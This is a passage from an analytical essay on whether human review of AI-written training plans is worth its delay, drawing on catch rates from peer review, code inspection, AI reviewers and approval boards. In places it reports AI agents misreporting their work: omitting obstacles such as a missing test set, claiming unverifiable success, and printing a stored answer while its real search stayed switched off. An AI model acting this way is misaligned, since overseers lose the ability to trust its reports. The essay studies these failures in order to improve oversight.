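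For a training plan, it matters whether c is measured per fault or per plan. Most of Godlee's reviewers found at least one weakness, which would have been enough to send a plan back. But a plan with eight serious faults is unusually bad, and finding two of them leaves six. If a plan has a single serious fault, the rate per fault applies, which was between a quarter and a third in these experiments.

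Adding reviewers helps less than a simple calculation suggests, because some faults are much harder to find than others. If each reviewer had a 30% chance of finding any given fault, three working independently would find 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. In Schroter's experiment, reviewers most often found a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, which over 60% of those who rejected the paper spotted. They were much worse at noticing errors to do with the context of the study. Suppose each reviewer has a 55% chance of finding an easy fault and a 5% chance of finding a hard one, and half of all faults are hard. One reviewer still finds 30% on average, but three find only 53%, and nearly all of the faults they miss are hard ones.

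Training reviewers has done little good. Schroter and colleagues tried workshops and a self-taught course, with small effects, and a review of ten studies by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. Checklists look more promising. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* describes a test on 119 reports of clinical trials. Newcomers using an online checklist correctly judged 6.39 of nine aspects of the reporting, compared with 5.03 for the journals' usual process. (This measure also gives credit for recognising adequate reporting, so it is not a pure catch rate.)

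People who review a training plan have advantages over the reviewers in the BMJ trial. They work at the company, can question the people involved and rerun a test, and will suffer if the run fails. They may also have more time. The trial's reviewers spent just under two hours on a paper, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, and a three-day review could allow much longer if the reviewer spends the time reading instead of clearing other work. On the other hand, whoever plants an error knows that someone can recognise it, while an error that arises by itself, in software or in nature, may be one that nobody would recognise.

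### Code inspections

Software inspections have produced the highest catch rates. In the Aetna trial that Fagan reported in 1976, inspectors found 38 (82%) of the 46 errors discovered by the end of the program's first six months in use. The true rate was lower if some errors were still undiscovered. The inspectors also had advantages that a reviewer of an AI-written training plan rarely has. The program was a few thousand lines long, one of the inspectors had written it, and they went through it methodically as a group.

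Giving human reviewers an AI-written review may not speed up their work or help them catch the most serious faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes a controlled study in which expert developers reviewed code with the help of AI-generated comments. They found more low-severity problems with the comments than without them, but not more high-severity ones. They also took just as long and were no more confident in their conclusions. The comments drew their attention to the places the AI had flagged.

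### Stopping sound work

A reviewer who is suspicious of everything will catch more faults but also reject more sound plans. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), people with PhD-level training in statistics judged 40 analyses without knowing that AI agents had done them. Three people judged each analysis from a summary of its design. The majority found no major error in 31 of the 40 (77.5%), while individual reviewers passed 69% on average.

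Together, these figures imply that individual reviewers rejected 11% to 20% of the analyses that the majority passed. If the majority was right, the false rejection rate was two to four times the 5% assumed in the invented example. That would raise the example's break-even threshold slightly, from 19% to between 20% and 22%, because each false rejection wastes only 5 days.

The reviewers' disagreement is more troubling than the rate. They scored 0.30 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement, so whether an analysis passed depended a good deal on who read it. If a company appoints one person to approve its plans, it will miss the errors that person tends to miss.

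### Why AI-written research is harder to check

Most of these catch rates were measured on work by people. There are reasons to expect lower rates when an AI research agent did the work and wrote the report, but few experiments have compared the two directly.

One problem is the volume of work to review. With Anthropic's eightfold increase in code, the same reviewers working the same hours would have an eighth as much time for each line. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that pressure to get through large quantities of AI-generated research will make reviewers more likely to miss mistakes, when there are also more mistakes to find.

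The same paper gives two reasons why each mistake may also be harder to see. First, reviewers know from experience what human errors look like, and an AI's may look different. Second, companies train models partly on human ratings, which reward answers that look right to a person. If raters consistently overlook some kind of error, training won't discourage it and may even encourage it. The errors that remain after training are then the ones reviewers are worst at catching. The paper argues for this effect without measuring it, but the argument would apply to any company that trains its agents on the judgement of the people who later review their plans.

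Good writing makes the problem worse. A junior colleague's clumsy report often shows where the author was confused, but an agent writes with the same assurance whether or not it has understood the experiment. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on office work in which people with fluent AI assistance felt they understood the material well but had learned the least. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) gives an example from software in which an agent writes an authoritative description of a code change but links it to the wrong problem report. The developer approves the description without checking, and the system then relies on it and chooses reviewers with the wrong expertise.

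People also come to trust a system that is usually right. *Trusting the Tool* divides the resulting errors into following bad advice and missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) observed 14 student and professional programmers and found that a bias towards the AI's suggestions affected 12.6% of the actions that involved AI.

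Reviewers of training plans will find it especially hard to stay alert because they get so little practice at spotting faults. If a company reviews one plan a month and 5% of plans have a serious fault, the reviewer sees a faulty plan about once every 20 months. In the other months, the reviewer will find no serious faults, however carefully they check.

Asking agents to explain their reasoning isn't a reliable remedy for over-reliance. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase it, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also helps. A company could show the reviewer the raw results of the small-scale tests and ask which changes belong in the large run before revealing the agent's selection. The reviewer and the agent could then discuss the differences.

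### Obstacles that never reach the report

Reviewers have particular trouble noticing omissions. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that in two of its tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

Suppose an agent has to test a change on three sets of questions and can't open the third. It averages the results from the other two and reports a 3% improvement. If the agent mentions the missing set, any reviewer can see the problem and ask for the test. If it doesn't, the report looks just like one from an agent that tested all three, and a reviewer would have to count the test sets in the logs to find out.

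Studies of human-written papers suggest that people rarely notice such gaps. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of clinical trials. AI reviewers have the same weakness. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and the seven that no system caught were all deletions. A checklist helps because it turns a gap in the text into an unanswered question. For example, it is better to ask an agent "Which of the planned tests did not run?" than "Is the plan ready?"

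Agents sometimes disclose problems with their results. The agent that compared models of buildings' energy use admitted in its own report that the result was uninterpretable, so a reviewer only had to read past the opening summary to find the problem. This may be the easiest kind of problem to catch, but a reviewer with many reports to approve in a short time could still miss it.

### A catch rate for each kind of fault

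The ranges in the table are rough judgements based on the evidence above, and they apply to one competent reviewer unless otherwise noted. The table omits crashes because they are obvious without review, usually early on.

| Kind of fault | Plausible catch rate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong question or unsupported conclusion | 25–50% | Planted errors in medical papers; human gates in economics |
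| Silent fault that produces a strange result | 30–70% | Reiter's experience, with no measured rate |
| Silent fault visible only in code or logs, short review | 0–10% | Four reviewers in the study by Queen and colleagues |
| The same, when a small team inspects the relevant code | 40–80% | Fagan's inspections |
| Missing test or undisclosed obstacle | 10–30% | Reporting deficiencies in clinical trials |

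Only the first row is based on much data. More than a thousand reviewers in the medical experiments consistently found between a quarter and a third of the errors, but none of them was reviewing AI research. The upper end of the first row's range depends on the economics experiment and on the assumption that colleagues with more time do better than unpaid referees. The other rows could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

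The overall catch rate, c, depends on the mix of faults. Suppose half of the serious faults in training plans are wrong questions or unsupported conclusions, which a reviewer catches 35% of the time, and half are buried in code, which a reviewer catches 5% of the time. Then c is 20%. In the invented example, where a review takes 3 days and a bad run wastes 45, the share of plans that must be faulty for review to break even rises from 17% to about 35%. If a team inspected the code and caught 60% of the buried faults, c would be about 48% and the break-even share about 15%, provided the review still took no more than 3 days. With a catch rate below 7%, review would lose time in this example even if every plan were faulty.

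Instead of relying on figures from medical journals, a company could test its own reviewers by slipping known faults into some of the plans they receive, then removing the faults before anyone starts a run. If the reviewers caught 9 of 30 such faults, the company would know their catch rate to within about 16 percentage points. That estimate would be imprecise, but still better evidence than anything now public about how well people review plans for training AI.

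## What automated checks catch without a human

A company that plants faults to test its human reviewers will overrate them if software would have caught the same faults. Anthropic already has Claude read proposed changes to its code before they merge, and a check like that takes minutes. Human reviewers should get credit only for the faults that tests, monitors and AI reviewers would have missed, which can be far fewer than the faults they catch.

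### Counting only the faults that remain

Suppose 100 plans each contain one serious fault. Automated checks catch 60 of the faults, and a person reading all 100 plans would catch 50. If the person's misses are unrelated to the software's, the person would catch half of the 40 faults that the checks missed, adding 20. But faults that are hard for software to find may also be hard for people. If the person catches only a fifth of the 40 missed faults, the review adds 8, and the other 42 faults the person catches are ones the checks already caught.

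The 3-day review in the invented example loses value in the same way. If 20% of plans are faulty and the reviewer catches 40% of the faults, the average gain is 0.4 × 43 × 20%, or about 3.4 days, slightly more than the delay. If automated checks catch 60% of the faults first, p falls to 8% and the gain drops to 1.4 days, so the review loses about 1.6 days on average. This assumes that the reviewer still catches 40% of the remaining faults. If that rate falls in the same proportion as above, to 16%, the gain is only about 13 hours.

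A fast check can catch far fewer faults than a slow one and still save time. An AI reviewer that took an hour and caught only 10% of serious faults would break even on time if about 1% of plans were faulty, not counting the time people spend on its false alarms. A company that cares about speed should therefore run the automated checks first, then decide whether enough faults remain to justify waiting for a person.

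### Bugs in code

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* introduced CRBugBench, which measures how much the bugs found by people and AI reviewers overlap. It contains 1,000 bugs from open-source projects. Human reviewers caught 500 of them before the code was merged, and people discovered the other 500 only afterwards. The AI reviewer can search the whole project but isn't told that the change contains a bug. It gets credit if one of its five top-ranked comments identifies the bug. The results for Claude Opus 5, the best model in the study, are below.

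| | AI reviewer found it | AI reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers had found it | 398 | 102 |
| Human reviewers had missed it | 321 | 179 |

People had found half of all the bugs, but only 36% of those the AI missed (102 of 281). That rate is about midway between the half and the fifth assumed above.

People found exactly half of the bugs only because the researchers chose equal numbers of each kind. If people had found 40%, and the AI had performed the same within each row, people would have found about 28% of the bugs the AI missed. With that 28% catch rate and p at 8%, the 3-day review would gain a little under one day.

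Some of the 102 bugs would not count as serious faults in a training plan. People were better than the AI reviewers at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at spotting severe bugs. AI reviewers are also improving quickly. The best one found 48% of the bugs in February 2026 and 72% in July, when a review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

Anthropic also looked back at its own mistakes and found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. Engineers had missed all of these bugs, so the comparable figure in CRBugBench is the 64% that Opus 5 found in the second row. Anthropic's lower figure may reflect harder bugs or an older model. Because both figures cover only bugs that people missed, they don't measure what people add to AI review, which the case for sign-off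 depends on.

The case for human review looks stronger for private code, which AI companies use to train their models. On 800 bugs from two large private codebases, the AI reviewers' detection rate fell by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of those bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source set. To find the others, a reviewer had to know how the rest of the project worked or run the code. The AI reviewers spent only about 8% of their steps running code.

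The AI reviewers also relied too heavily on what the code's author had written. In one case, a code comment and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do, and every model approved the change even though the code did something else. An agent's confident explanation of a training plan could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way, but a human reviewer who knows how the training software behaves might notice that the explanation doesn't match it.

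*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower results with older models. The best systems tested found about a third of 174 known defects in open-source Python code, including nearly half of the severe ones and about a quarter of those of medium severity. The commercial tool Gemini Code Assist found only 8% of the defects, although 78% of its comments were useful. A company that judged its AI reviewer by how sensible the comments sounded could badly overestimate how many defects it catches, and so underestimate p.

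### Written plans and research logs

Besides writing code, whoever prepares a training plan has to decide which changes to include and whether the small-scale tests justify them, and no compiler can check that reasoning.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied plain-language files, somewhat like written plans, that tell coding agents how to work on a project. They collected 1,962 concerns that human reviewers had raised about changes to such files. Three widely used coding agents reviewed the same changes and raised only 1.3 to 3.9% of those concerns. The human reviewers often objected that a rule was factually wrong, out of date or unnecessary. For example, one file told agents to use a version of the programming language Go that did not yet exist. The agents commented more on how the files were organised.

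This result is weaker evidence against the agents than it looks. Agents got no credit for valid concerns that no person had raised, and many of the human concerns were probably minor. The agents also used their standard code-review commands without web access, and most of the changes came with other files to review. People were not very attentive either, since more than 70% of the changes to instruction files received no substantive review. The result mainly suggests that people and AI reviewers notice different things in written instructions. If the same is true of training plans, a human reviewer might add more than the results from code suggest.

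AI reviewers do better on research when they can see all the evidence. Before applying their AI judge to 800 research runs, Fei and colleagues compared two versions of it with human experts on 50 of the runs. The simpler version read a transcript once and found 63.5% of the problems that the experts had identified. The other could read the code, data, logs and report, run programs, and follow a checklist. It found 80.7% of the problems and raised fewer false alarms. About 85% of the problems it reported matched the experts' labels, compared with 70% for the simpler version.

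The second version differed in several ways, so the comparison can't separate the effect of seeing the files from the effect of the structured review. It also can't show whether the judge would find problems that experts miss, because the experts' labels were treated as the correct answers. Three experts needed five rounds of labelling to agree on how to apply the categories. One person reviewing a plan alone for three days would probably not match them, so a company can't assume that person would find the missing fifth.

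### Checking that the evidence exists

Some of the easiest checks to run require no scientific judgment. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) tests a system that rejects an agent's claim of success unless there is a record of the work. Before a task starts, three AI agents must all approve a list of the evidence that would prove success, such as particular files and measurements. Afterward, a program checks that the log contains the run, that the run finished, and that the files exist.

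Chen gave the agent eight small machine learning tasks. When the agent only had instructions to criticise its own work, it claimed success on all eight, but Chen could verify none of the claims. With both gates, seven tasks passed, and the first gate blocked the eighth because its list of evidence contained a placeholder instead of a real record. The comparison exaggerates the improvement somewhat, since the agent without gates didn't have to log its results where the checker would look for them. Chen also used a model that was already old, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

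Chen's third version, with only the gate at the end, is more relevant to sign-off. In one task the agent promised eight measurements, but its code recorded five. The final gate rejected the result after the agent had done the computing. With both gates, the first detected the mismatch before the task began, and the agent corrected its list. All eight tasks took 28 minutes with only the final gate, 26 with both, and 24 with neither. The two-minute saving comes from a single run of each version and could be chance. Still, catching an error before the computing is how a review before a run is supposed to save time, and here it needed no person.

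These gates can't verify that the science is right. Chen's sample list requires the prediction error to lie between 0 and 5. That check would have stopped the Amazon run described earlier, whose error began at 17.08, but it would not catch a bug that made a useless change look like a 2% improvement.

An agent can also produce convincing evidence without doing the work. In one run that Fei and colleagues examined, an agent had to search for the best way to reduce errors in a quantum computer. Its program contained a real search, but the search was turned off by default, and the program printed a stored answer instead. A checker would have found working code, a finished run and a plausible result. To discover this, it would have needed to trace which part of the program actually ran, or read the agent's documentation, which openly described the arrangement.

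### Lenient reviewers and shared mistakes

Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) interviews James Zou, a computer scientist who has studied AI reviewing in large experiments. He considers AI strongest on things a reader can check, such as a number in a table that differs from the one in the text. It is weaker at judging whether research is new or important, and some of those judgments border on flattery. For a training plan, AI would be good at checking that the reported gains match the logs, but less reliable at deciding whether the right tests were run.

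Different AI reviewers can reach very different verdicts. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three agents each scored the same 117 agent-written papers, and the most lenient agent's average score was 2.8 points higher than the strictest's. The gap arose mainly because one agent was generous to everybody and another was harsh, not because agents favoured their own work. A company could correct for this by testing each reviewer on plans whose quality it already knows.

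A bias towards AI-written work would be harder to correct. In simulations in *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers tended to overrate AI-written papers, partly because they preferred the style. They also gave too much credit for revisions. An agent that kept rewriting a faulty plan might therefore win approval without fixing the fault.

Having a different model review the work may help, because a model can share blind spots with another copy of itself. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors between them. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's model raised the share to 56.7%. But two reviews by the best outside model, GPT-5.4, did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been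 the better reviewer. The study is small, and Song had to exclude some records of uncertain origin.

Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Song cites research on more than 350 models, which found that on one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong answers, models choosing among them at random would agree only a third of the time. The mistakes of more accurate models were also more alike, so adding a second strong model as a reviewer may help less as models improve.

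Someone who learned from watching training runs fail might notice something that every available model overlooks, which is one of the better reasons to keep a person in the process. But this advantage would shrink if reviewers prepared by reading an AI's summary of the plan, or if the models had learned their standards from the same kind of people.

### Judgment or the power to refuse

In the shadow evaluations, Kirgis and colleagues compared the AI reviewers' criticisms with the human experts' and found many of the same points. The expert on the personas paper complained that the agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits it studied. The agent's own AI reviewer had made the same point, calling those traits "the friendliest possible case". On the other paper, both the expert and the AI reviewer objected that a few failed attempts did not show that the whole approach was useless.

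These reviews changed little because nothing forced the agents to stop. Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents kept adding caveats. The AI reviews also listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important. When one outside AI tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave its verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

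A person might have rescued these projects, but so might an AI reviewer with the power to reject the plan. Such a reviewer might also have rejected good work. Both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or rejected everything. In the economics experiment, the person who stopped the insurance study acted on a fault that software had found.

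Fei and colleagues similarly suggest that if an agent writes that its own result is uninterpretable, the system could refuse the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. This simple rule would address the most common failure in their study, delivering work despite a known flaw. It wouldn't help when an agent has never considered an alternative explanation, because the report would then contain no admission to trigger the rule.

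An automatic refusal has to be hard to evade. Suppose an AI reviewer catches a particular fault 80% of the time. If an agent submits the same plan five times and each review is independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one review misses the fault. The reviewer therefore needs a record of earlier refusals, and the agent should have to show what it changed when it resubmits.

Someone also needs the authority to overrule the AI reviewer when it wrongly rejects a plan. A company might let the AI approve plans on its own and send only the rejected ones to a person. If the AI rejected 10% of plans and each appeal took 3 days, the average delay across all plans would be 0.3 days. This arrangement could be worth having, but the person would spend the time rescuing sound plans and would never see the faults that the AI missed. Catching those faults is the benefit claimed for human sign-off.

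The argument for human review holds only if people judge plans better than AI does, at least on plans AI would approve. The closest direct comparison is Anthropic's next-step study, in which the best model beat weak human choices 64% of the time and strong ones about 20% of the time. If those rates held generally, the model would make the better choice more than half the time only if over 68% of the human choices were weak. That seems unlikely for experienced researchers, so on this evidence people still have better judgment overall.

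This evidence is limited, though, because the judge could see how the human's choice had turned out but had to guess how the model's would have turned out. More importantly, the study tested who could propose the better step, whereas a reviewer has to recognise a bad plan, which may be easier than thinking of a good one for both people and AI.

The model was also useful where the researchers were weaker, and the reverse may be true. To benefit from both, a company would need to know which is right when they disagree. Often nobody knows before a training run, and the cheapest way to find out may be another small-scale test.

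### What a proof checker changes

In mathematics, an automated check can settle whether a proof is correct. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

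In Lean, the author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. If a sign error breaks the argument, the program rejects the proof, even if many human readers would have missed the error. A person who reads an accepted proof afterwards therefore won't find mistakes in the reasoning itself.

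A person still has to confirm that the formal theorem is the one mathematicians care about, because an agent could prove something that resembles a famous conjecture but is much easier. This requires reading only the statement and its definitions, which may fill one page, rather than a proof that fills fifty. For the 400 or so manuscripts without formal proof code, readers have to follow the whole argument.

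AI experiments rarely have a validated outside check. Ding and colleagues surveyed systems that automate research and found nine whose developers said they closed the loop, meaning that the system uses its own results to decide what to do next. Seven of these only re-ran their experiments mechanically, and an eighth was supported only by its developers' word. The ninth, which did have a validated outside check, searched for new materials and was corrected by physical measurements. It predated language-model agents.

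A computer can check a theorem without experimental data because the theorem follows from its definitions. But an experimental claim such as "This change will make our next model 20% cheaper to train" is a prediction about a run that nobody has done. A program can confirm that the small-scale tests used the same compute, that the reported averages are correct and that no test data leaked into training. These checks don't establish that the gain will hold at a thousand times the scale. Only the large run can establish that, and a review beforehand is meant to avoid wasting that run.

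A program can check some parts of a plan nearly as decisively as a proof checker checks a proof. In past runs, a program could have detected the reported leak in Gemini 2 Pro, the public code in OpenAI's internal tests, and the missing ablations in the plan for Meta's Behemoth. A company that runs such checks can't credit its human reviewers with catching these faults.

Behemoth's chunked attention was a different sort of problem, because someone had to think to request a test on long texts. An AI reviewer could have done that too, but the evidence from written instructions suggests it might not have raised the same questions as a person.

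## Required approval and the speed of work

A reviewer who asks better questions than the software can still slow a company down if plans wait weeks for an answer. In the invented example, a review takes 3 days (D) and the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound plans (f). Nobody seems to have published either number for large training runs. Data from ordinary software development suggests that much of the delay is waiting time. A company can keep that time short for a few important plans, but not for everything its agents produce.

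### Where the time goes

Before a run can start, someone has to prepare the case for it, the plan waits for a free reviewer, the reviewer reads it, and the team does any rework. Preparation, waiting and reading make up D. Rework counts as F if the plan was faulty and as part of R if it was sound.

Preparation can take a long time. An engineer at the bank Morgan Stanley counted 81 steps to create and approve the paperwork for a single line of code, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. An AI agent could fill in such forms in minutes, but a longer file takes longer to read. If the team writes the case while the last small-scale tests are running, preparation adds nothing to D.

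LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) measures the wait for review separately from the review itself. LinearB, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, analysed 8.1 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. At the 75th percentile, a change written by an AI agent waited 17.6 hours for a reviewer to start, compared with 3.4 hours for a change written without AI. The time from the start of review to merging, including any fixes, was 6.4 hours for the agent's change and 4.2 hours for the other. The agent's change therefore waited about five times as long for a reviewer, while the review took about 50% longer. LinearB suspects that reviewers put off AI-written changes because they are larger, look unfamiliar and have no clear owner.

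### How a queue builds up

Suppose one person reviews every plan and takes a day on average to read each one. If plans arrive at random and reading times vary widely, the average wait is the reading time × load ÷ (1 − load), where load is the share of the reviewer's time spent reading.

| Reviewer's load | Average wait before reading starts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 day |
| 80% | 4 days |
| 90% | 9 days |
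| 95% | 19 days |

A reviewer with plenty of free time soon catches up when three plans arrive on the same morning. A reviewer who is busy 95% of the time has only one free day in twenty, so a backlog can last for weeks. (If every plan took exactly one day to read, the waits would be half as long.)

At 90% load, adding a second reviewer cuts the average wait from 9 days to about a quarter of a day. Each reviewer would then be free more than half the time, which a manager might mistake for waste. Another remedy is to accept less work for review. *The final bottleneck* gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust.

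Large training runs are rare enough to avoid most of this delay. If the reviewer with a 90% load always takes the plan for a large run next, after finishing the current review, that plan waits a little under a day on average. Booking the reviewer in advance could remove that wait too. But a company can't give priority to everything, so requiring approval for every small-scale test would create the queue that makes review slow.

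### Reviewing AI-written code

Anthropic calls human code review a new bottleneck and cites Amdahl's law, the principle that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit how much faster the whole can get. Suppose a change takes 8 hours to write and 2 to review. If AI makes the writing eight times as fast, the whole job takes 3 hours instead of 10, which is only about 3.3 times as fast. Even if the writing were instant, the 2 hours of review would keep the job from being more than five times as fast.

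This problem is recent. In an early 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned experienced open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI, and tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18% and the new ones' by 4%, but both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR considers them very weak evidence because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. It thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times.

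The most detailed evidence on what happens to review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that each engineer should merge twice as many changes within a year. The data covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI had written about 90% of the changes and the company had roughly reached its target.

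The number of changes had grown 3.1 times and the number of people reviewing them only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. In the queue example, doubling a reviewer's load from 45% to 90% would raise the average wait from 0.8 days to 9. The company avoided that kind of delay by having people review less. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

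Among changes that people did review, AI-written ones took only about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They received slightly more comments but no more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues think reviewers were engaging more with the code rather than finding more to fix.

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) describes a much bigger slowdown. Using two years of data from 22,000 developers, Faros compared each team's periods of lowest and highest AI use and found that the median review time had risen fivefold. The average code change had also grown by 51%, which would lengthen reviews whoever wrote the code. Faros sells engineering analytics, and its comparison can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed over those two years.

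Open-source projects show the opposite pattern. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that project members merged agents' changes several times faster than people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found only a negligible difference in the same direction. One reason may be that the person who started the agent often approves its work. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, that person was the only one to examine 40% of agents' changes, whereas 21.5% of human-written changes lacked an independent reviewer. Whether agents' changes get more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that person counts as independent. Anyone writing a sign-off rule would have to decide this too, because researchers can quickly approve plans from agents they supervise but may be checking their own ideas.

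None of these studies measured D for a training plan. For a large run with a reviewer booked in advance, 1 to 3 days seems achievable, most of it reading. Without such planning, even a small amount of work could take much longer. Porter and colleagues measured 21 working days for code inspections at Lucent.

### Sound work that gets sent back

Reviewers seem to be warier of agents' work than of people's. According to LinearB, to rank in the top tenth, a team had to merge within 30 days more than 95% of changes written without AI, but only 71% of those written by agents. Most teams struggled to merge more than 60% of agents' changes. Engineering leaders told LinearB that reviewers sometimes reject an AI-written change "not because the code is wrong" but because they can't trust code they don't fully understand.

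These figures don't give a value for f. Some of the rejected changes were bad, and developers abandoned others. At the company in He and colleagues' study, AI-written changes were merged about as often as other changes, so a large gap is not inevitable.

Reviewers may judge the author as well as the work. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, examined 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics dominated the outcome, for both people and agents. This could be because good developers submit good changes. But if reviewers rely on reputation, they will miss mistakes by a trusted agent and hold up sound plans from an unfamiliar one.

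In the example, a false rejection wastes 5 days. It can waste far more if the plan has to rejoin a queue, and the returning plan also makes everyone else wait longer. Suppose the reviewer with a 90% load sends back 5% of the plans they read, and each returns for another full reading. The load rises to 94.7% and the average wait doubles from 9 days to 18. If the reviewer sends back 10%, the returning plans take up all of the reviewer's remaining time and the queue grows without limit.

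A company can avoid much of this by letting reviewers ask about a plan they don't understand before refusing it. If the team answers the same afternoon, the question delays the work by a few hours instead of 5 days. Asking first lowers R even if reviewers remain just as suspicious, and a company can easily arrange such conversations for a handful of large runs a year.

### Approval boards in software companies

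The best-known evidence against required approval comes from DORA, a research programme at Google that surveys people who build and run software. Many large companies send important changes to a change advisory board, a group outside the team that decides whether to allow them. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reported that teams needing outside approval delivered changes more slowly, released less often and took longer to recover from failures, while their changes failed just as often as those of other teams. The book calls such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in *Team Topologies*).

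DORA's 2019 survey found that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be among the low performers. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that colleagues review each other's changes during development, with automated tests to catch problems early. It warns that members of an approval board may be too far from the work to understand its consequences. It also says that a slow process encourages teams to release changes in large batches, which are riskier, and that the survey data supported this.

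The UK's Financial Conduct Authority also questioned whether the boards that review software changes at financial firms provide much assurance. It examined over a million changes and found that boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed. Some boards rejected nothing in 2019.

A high approval rate is weaker evidence against review than it looks, however. In the invented example with 20% of plans faulty, the reviewer approves 88% of plans and still saves the company a little time on average. A board may also improve the changes it approves, because teams prepare more carefully when they know someone will read their work. But a board that approves everything for a year has to show that its review improves the changes.

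DORA's surveys can't show that outside approval caused the poor results. Respondents describe their own team's practices and performance, and the researchers look for statistical relationships between the answers. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) drew on nearly 5,000 responses and more than 100 hours of qualitative data, but a larger sample doesn't solve this problem. Toby Weston, who helped run the survey at Deutsche Bank, suspected that experienced teams judged themselves more harshly than inexperienced ones.

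Failures could also be the cause of approval requirements, since DORA notes that companies often add approvals after something goes wrong. This could hide a real benefit. Suppose companies with fragile old systems would see 20% of their changes fail without an approval board and 15% with one. If companies with simpler systems have no board and a failure rate of 15%, a survey will show no difference between the two groups, even though the boards prevent a quarter of the failures at the companies that have them. The finding that approval slows delivery is easier to believe, because waiting for a meeting takes time.

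In a conference talk, Stanke and Elemary present a case study of the restaurant chain Wendy's, which identified its approval board as the main constraint on delivering software and replaced it with a much lighter process. They report that releases became faster and better in quality. But they worked on the change themselves, and Wendy's was modernising other things at the same time.

DORA's more recent work finds that AI raises output but often reduces stability where a company's engineering foundations are weak (summarised in Harvey 2025, *DORA 2025*). Faros disputes that strong foundations protect a company, because problems increased in its data regardless of how well organised the company had been. Kodus' *DORA 2026*, a software vendor's summary of DORA's latest report, lists the extra effort of reviewing AI-written code among the reasons productivity can fall at first after a company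 adopts AI. None of this work tests approval before a training run.

### Why a large training run is different

The company that He and colleagues studied handled about 7,000 changes a month. Delaying each one by three days would have done the company serious harm. A leading AI company starts far fewer large training runs, perhaps several a year, so its reviewers can give each run more attention than an advisory board gives a software change.

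DORA advises teams to release small changes, watch for problems and correct them quickly, which works because programmers can easily undo a change. A team can't release a training run in small pieces or easily undo a mistake in it, although it can catch some mistakes with small-scale tests and limit the damage from others by stopping the run early.

DORA's warning about large batches applies to AI research. If every large run needs a slow approval, a team has a reason to put more untested changes into each run. When the result is disappointing, the team has more possible causes to investigate. A company could lose more time this way than the review itself takes.

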